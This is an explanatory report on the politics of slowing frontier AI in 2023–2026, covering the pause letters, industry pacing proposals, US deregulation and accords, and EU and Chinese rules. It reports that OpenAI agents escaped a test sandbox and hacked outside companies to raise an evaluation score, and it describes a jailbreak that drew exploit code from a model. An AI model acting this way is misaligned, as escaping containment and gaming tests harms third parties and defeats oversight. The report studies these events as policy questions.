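# Economic Growth, AI Regulation and the Prospects for Slowing Frontier AI

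## What does slowing frontier AI mean, and who has asked for it?

Since 2023, researchers, public figures and, most recently, the heads of the leading AI companies have asked for slower development of the most capable AI systems. Most governments have instead promoted AI for its economic benefits. A "slowdown" is any deliberate reduction in the speed of this development. Requests range from a legal prohibition to only having the means to slow down ready in case they are needed.

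### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is now far behind. Only a few companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI).

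Developers make such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit the training data. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a standard language model, engineers use a rule of thumb. Each token of training text (a word or piece of a word) costs about six operations per parameter, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction, so

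training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the compute from the chips instead. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

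Compute appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. But compute is a loose proxy for ability. Better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and the rule of thumb leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers refine a model by trial and error on tasks.

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, including writing code, running experiments and choosing which experiment to run next. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop that may follow, in which each AI generation speeds up the making of the next. A company can automate much of its research without getting much of a loop. Suppose one generation takes ten months to build and each generation cuts the time needed for its successor by a fifth. The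 generations would take 10 months, 8, 6.4 and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into 50 months. But if each advance also takes a quarter more work than the last, the two effects cancel and every generation still takes ten months. Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the loop was "starting to happen" across the industry and that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer.

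Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. But since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, so an American official who promises to promote Super Intelligence may mean only chatbots and data centres.

### Four policies that people confuse

A useful test is to ask what each policy would allow a company that has passed every safety check and has chips standing idle.

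Ordinary safety rules set conditions on a model but let its developer start training a stronger one at any time. In June 2026 Amodei proposed such rules for the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, bioweapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block an unsafe release. Testing takes time, so these rules can slow a company down, but only as a side effect. Some American states already have frontier safety laws. Their sponsors described recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

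Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping them. A company could keep training, but it might have to take smaller steps or wait between models, even if its test results were clean. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 is a form of pacing because it includes agreed limits on the rate of progress.

A pause means that developers stop improving frontier models for a fixed time or until a condition is met. They could still use their chips to serve existing customers or run safety experiments, but not to train stronger models. The standard example is the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter.

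A ban until stated conditions are met differs from a pause mainly in what it targets. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for prohibiting a kind of system that does not yet exist, and on its face would let companies keep improving their models up to that point. Someone could therefore consistently support the ban and oppose a pause. In practice, the ban may have much the same effect as a pause. No one can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would probably have to set a limit short of it, and that limit might be close to the current frontier.

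### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, starting immediately. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make a complying system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures.

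The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the requested pause covered neither all AI research and development nor the use of products already on the market. The letter contains no measure, in FLOP or anything else, of what counts as "more powerful" than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so an inspector would have had very little to check against.

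No leading company paused. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what had happened by that September: hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, said of the six months, "No new laws have passed." The institute is not a neutral judge of its own letter, and ChatGPT's release a few months before the letter had already given politicians enough reason to hold hearings.

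The company heads did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that year. They and several hundred others declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement did not commit them to any action. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei among the signers.

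On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed up with the Statement on Superintelligence, which was shorter and made a stronger demand. Its signers call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that it would be built safely and kept under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". The signers were an unusually varied group. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), mentions the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the institute has since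 counted 134,015.

Signers disagree about what the statement means. One of them, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause called for in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both documents, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The difference depends on how hard the two conditions are to meet, but the one-sentence text does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or what poll or vote would count as buy-in. If a few prominent dissenters were enough to prevent a consensus, the prohibition could last indefinitely.

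The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's preamble, which BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes, describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin's definition is "most cognitive tasks". A model that beat every human at mathematics, programming and biology but managed people badly might meet Hardin's definition but not the preamble's. The institute did not ask for a slowdown of AI short of superintelligence. Hardin wrote that the signers were calling for controllable tools in health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development".

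### The requests of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had escaped a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

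On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks the U.S. government to back international work on the tools, both technical and for governance, that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

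The signatories asked for tools that could slow frontier AI, but they did not ask anyone to use them. They set no date for a slowdown and no threshold that would trigger one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something for use "if it ever becomes necessary".

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on the day of publication, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), and nearly a quarter of those were anonymous. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, and a later version of the site lists 1,386. The signers' seniority is more striking than their number. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

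The request was modest, and the personal comments on the site suggest that people who want quite different things signed it. The 1,386 signatures should therefore not all be counted as support for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge of a "possible need" for coordination. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

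Amodei went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of an employee. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. They look at the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
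2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

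Only the second and third steps would limit how fast anyone develops AI. The embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but a company could host them without slowing down at all. Amodei also limited his own proposal, saying that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the endorsements arrived within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details "need working through". All three endorsed the direction, but only Altman made a promise. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (AFP and Reuters, in The Times of Israel) reports that he would commit OpenAI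 to similar outside oversight, with more to follow. In November Amodei expanded the plan into an outline for legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Others thought the September plan went too far or not far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their own pace without waiting for Washington. If they did not, he wrote, the plan was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic could let in evaluators on its own, but the limits on speed depended on government help. When asked the next day whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

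## Why has the United States put growth ahead of binding rules?

Trump turned down the slowdown call in September 2026, continuing a policy he had begun on his first day back in office. His administration had already cancelled a federal reporting requirement for frontier developers, tried to stop states from writing their own AI laws, and let companies decide whether to show the government new models before release. Officials defend this policy mainly by citing economic growth and rivalry with China. The one large exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

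### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's order required any company training a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a release.

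Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the administration described Biden's rules as "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". That is strong language for rules that mostly required reporting. In a second order three days later, Trump told agencies to undo what they had done under Biden's order and to write a plan for keeping American dominance in AI. His stated aims were "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

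Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may benefit the company more than the public. Sacks made much the same charge against Amodei nineteen months later.

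America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered, came out in July 2025. Trump said that day that the United States would do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The plan contained more than 90 federal actions, by CIO Dive's count, under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres, and diplomacy and security abroad. It called for agencies to find and remove regulations that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also called for federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks, and for more research into how the models work inside, but it did not propose requiring companies to wait for the results.

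### The fight over state laws

Cancelling a federal order does not change state law, and many states were writing AI laws. Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were promoting similar language that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress again declined to adopt it.

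Trump then tried to achieve part of this by executive order, signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal money, such as funding from the federal programme for extending broadband, according to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

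Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, predicted that the order would face legal hurdles. A president cannot strike down a state law by executive order. A court has to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute.

The order has had modest results so far. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were regulating more six months after the order. Legislators had given up on some broad bills that governors thought too hard on the industry, and were returning with narrower ones on how chatbots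 interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

Congress has not settled the matter either. In March 2026 the White House sent it a legislative framework that included pre-emption, and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June. In late November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was still arguing that no president or agency can nullify a state AI law. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the group has contested every federal attempt since the December order. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, though a federal standard might follow.

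The economic case for a single national rulebook is reasonable, because without one a company that sells the same model in fifty states must either meet the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain several versions. But the 2025 clause offered no national rulebook to replace the states' rules. It would have left frontier developers with almost no AI-specific law, which suggests that uniformity was not the only aim.

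### A review that companies may decline

The administration moved towards reviewing frontier AI because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to it in April 2026, and it could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. PPC Land reports that by May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government assess their models before release, and White House aides had drafted an order to request 90 days of early access.

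Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called Trump. Senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not delay a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The version he signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance.

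Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is one. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may choose those partners together with officials. Companies are not required to do any of this. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

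The tests measure only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or automate most AI research. Automated AI research was the employees' main worry in *Pacing the Frontier*.

Observers disagreed about whether a voluntary review could work. According to PPC Land, the consultant Craig McDonogh argued that careful companies would take part while careless ones would decline and face no consequences. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the American frontier companies to join, if only to head off stricter rules. Ferren seems to have been right about the largest of them, though McDonogh's objection still applies to all other companies. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI went over the finished framework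 at the White House in early August.

### The answer to the slowdown call

Amodei's plan of 12 September needed federal measures that this policy had avoided. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for compulsory outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety.

Reporters put the question to Trump the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" but named none. He blamed unspecified "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

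Trump was blunter on 14 September, when he phoned in to a Los Angeles conference where Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, was speaking. "It's a hoax," Trump said of the companies' concerns. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

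Huang has called the risks of AI overblown. He knows the technology well, but Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, so his view counts for less than a disinterested expert's.

Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs its advisory council on science and technology, took a different line. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models frightened them, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He has a point, since OpenAI had paused its own training in July, after its agents hacked outside companies, and needed nobody's consent to do it. But he did not address the companies' main argument, that competition keeps any of them from slowing down alone. To slow down together, they may need permission in the form of the antitrust waiver.

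Trump and Sacks also contradicted each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the leaders wanted regulation because it would protect them from newer competitors. The same rules could hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them. If Trump was right about the effect of the rules, the companies' call for regulation is evidence that they were sincere.

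Leaders in Congress wanted action but did not say what it should be. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said AI needed "some guardrails" that let America keep its edge over China, and proposed a meeting of the industry's leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted "decisive action" to slow development.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the executives did gather round a White House table. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Most sent their chief executives, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company while Altman was presenting new products in California. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

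1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

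The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements and no penalty for companies that ignore it, but it leaves room for later "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

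The third layer overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, although an outside auditor may have less access than an embedded evaluator. The accord does not limit the rate of progress, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

The accord also depends on executives listening to the auditors. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have helped. But if the board also ignores a warning, the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside, and the accord gives officials no power to act if they find out.

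### Which documents support which reasons

Growth is the best-documented reason. It appears as "economic competitiveness" in the order of 23 January 2025, and it was the main theme of Vance's speech in Paris. In the June 2026 order, Trump claimed to have "unleashed tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI" by removing his predecessor's constraints. None of these texts includes an estimate of how much growth Biden's reporting duty had prevented, or of how much a compulsory 30-day review would cost. Trump's claim is also doubtful, because investment in AI was already rising steeply while Biden's order was in force.

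Rivalry with China is more prominent in what officials say publicly. It was behind Trump's July 2025 promise to do "whatever it takes" and his remarks in Ireland, and Johnson has made the same argument. Trump's June 2026 order referred only to unnamed "adversaries". The rivalry is a weaker argument against regulation than it sounds, because it counts only against rules that would delay AI development by more time than America can spare. Amodei would use the lead over China to slow down, whereas Trump wants to keep all of it and has suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

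Doubt about the danger appears in Trump's and Huang's remarks but has little support in the official texts. In the June order Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and the accord he promoted calls for companies to watch for biological and chemical risks and for failures of alignment. The administration would not have asked for this if it thought the whole subject was a hoax. Most likely, officials take hacking seriously, while the president dismisses the idea that AI could escape human control. Stanciuc reports that Trump rejected fears of extinction outright three days before his remarks in Ireland.

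The argument from liability law rests on a social media post in which Sacks wrote that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. He was commenting on their motives, but his point implies that the courts already give them a reason to be careful. The closest provision in the June order instructs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, which is criminal law aimed at users, not developers. Liability is also limited because a court can make a company pay only after the harm has happened, and only as much as the company has. That may be enough for a data breach, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

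The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, combines several of these reasons. It says the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them" and get the "best and safest tech" into use quickly to defeat threats. On this view, rapid deployment is itself a security measure. Ten days after the fact sheet came out, the Commerce Department decided that this was not true of two models.

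### The exception: two models blocked in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company whom Reuters quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

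Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the White House asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and Amodei declined.

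On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

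Lutnick used export-control law because no federal law allows the government to block an AI model as such. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets his department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on existing regulations that let it require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He stretched both powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that users normally reach a model over the internet without receiving a copy, and that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access is not an export. The law firm also found no precedent for applying rules about particular hostile countries to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

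The evidence was also disputed. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it described a test that others could repeat. The government's case is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was necessary.

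Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. They were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

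The outcome makes the voluntary order of 2 June look less voluntary. Lutnick did not technically violate it, because Trump had only ruled out using that order to create a licensing requirement, and Lutnick used another law. But Anthropic had declined a request and then needed a licence. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first, at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described this as the beginning of government control over frontier releases. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

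Security outweighed growth here under fairly unusual conditions. The danger was hacking, which officials already took seriously, and Lutnick could point to foreign intelligence services that might exploit it. The direct burden fell mostly on one company and its customers and lasted less than three weeks. The letter also left Anthropic free to train stronger models, so it was not a slowdown of frontier development. Amodei's request in September differed in almost every respect. The danger he described came from the AI systems themselves, and his remedy would have restrained the whole American industry indefinitely.

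In OpenAI's accident in July, its agents broke into two companies, and the government responded with an accord that has no penalties. Yet it threatened criminal penalties over the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5, even though Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of the model that had led to harm. Since severity does not explain the difference, the reason may be that China could gain from a jailbroken Fable 5, but not obviously from an OpenAI agent cheating on a test. If so, the rivalry with China that officials cite against a slowdown also made them block a release.

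A less flattering explanation is that the June letter may have been partly motivated by an earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge blocked that step as retaliation for protected speech. OpenAI's restricted launch counts against this explanation, since OpenAI had no such dispute and still held its model back when officials asked. Anthropic wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but did not object to the government having the power to block a model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. When another member asked about rulemaking,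 Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

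## Have other governments made the same choice?

Every large economy promotes AI, but governments differ in what they require of the companies that build it. The European Union has binding rules for frontier models, backed by fines. China's binding rules mostly concern what chatbots may tell the public. Britain promised a frontier AI law in 2024 and still lacks one, while India has decided it does not need one yet. None of these governments limits how fast a company may improve its models, although the EU comes closest.

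### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for a program that sorted job applications and almost none for a spam filter. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models. They finished the law in 2024, so the EU does not seem to have been slow to restrict advanced AI.

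Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, where the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning it could do harm across the whole European market. Biden's reporting threshold was ten times higher. A 100-day training run on 10,000 modern chips would exceed the European threshold but not Biden's.

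The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn, a power that no American statute gives officials.

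The act describes these duties only broadly. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses the code must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the main argument for loosening Europe's rules in a report to the Commission in September 2024. He argued that Europe's productivity had fallen behind America's largely because Europe had missed out on digital technology. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Complying with these laws costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, so rules aimed at the largest companies can protect them from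 European start-ups. A year later, Draghi asked the Commission to pause the next stage of the AI Act, which contains the rules for high-risk uses.

The Commission proposed much of what he wanted that November, in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval at the end of the month.

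The omnibus postponed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. It also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery and, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, simplified the duties of smaller organisations. Lawmakers added one restriction, a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material.

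Late technical standards were another reason for the delay, besides competitiveness. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research found that they had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Enforcing the high-risk rules on the original date would have held companies to requirements that the standards bodies had not finished specifying.

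The legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the act overregulation and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems right about the high-risk rules, most of which will take effect later in much the same form.

The omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, which have applied since August 2025. Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the Commission's AI Office kept its August 2026 date for starting to enforce them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Draghi's argument is also weaker here because few European companies train models above the threshold, so delaying these duties would have helped mainly American ones.

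At the end of 2026, the EU can fine a frontier developer that skips its safety tests, but it cannot yet apply the high-risk rules to an employer whose software discriminates against job applicants. In the United States, frontier developers are the ones without binding federal rules.

### China's growth plan and its censors

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan calls for AI in factories, laboratories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It puts more weight on using AI than the American plan of the previous month, which was about leading the world in the technology.

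Chinese companies also face stricter controls before release than American ones. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values" in what the system produces. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

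A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 500 more questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

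This amounts to a licence, and China introduced it before the EU finished its AI Act. But a model could answer questions about Tiananmen Square to the authorities' satisfaction and still be able to automate most AI research. The Chinese authorities do discuss loss of control, notably in a safety framework from September 2025, but that framework is not binding. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan.

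### Britain, India, Japan and South Korea

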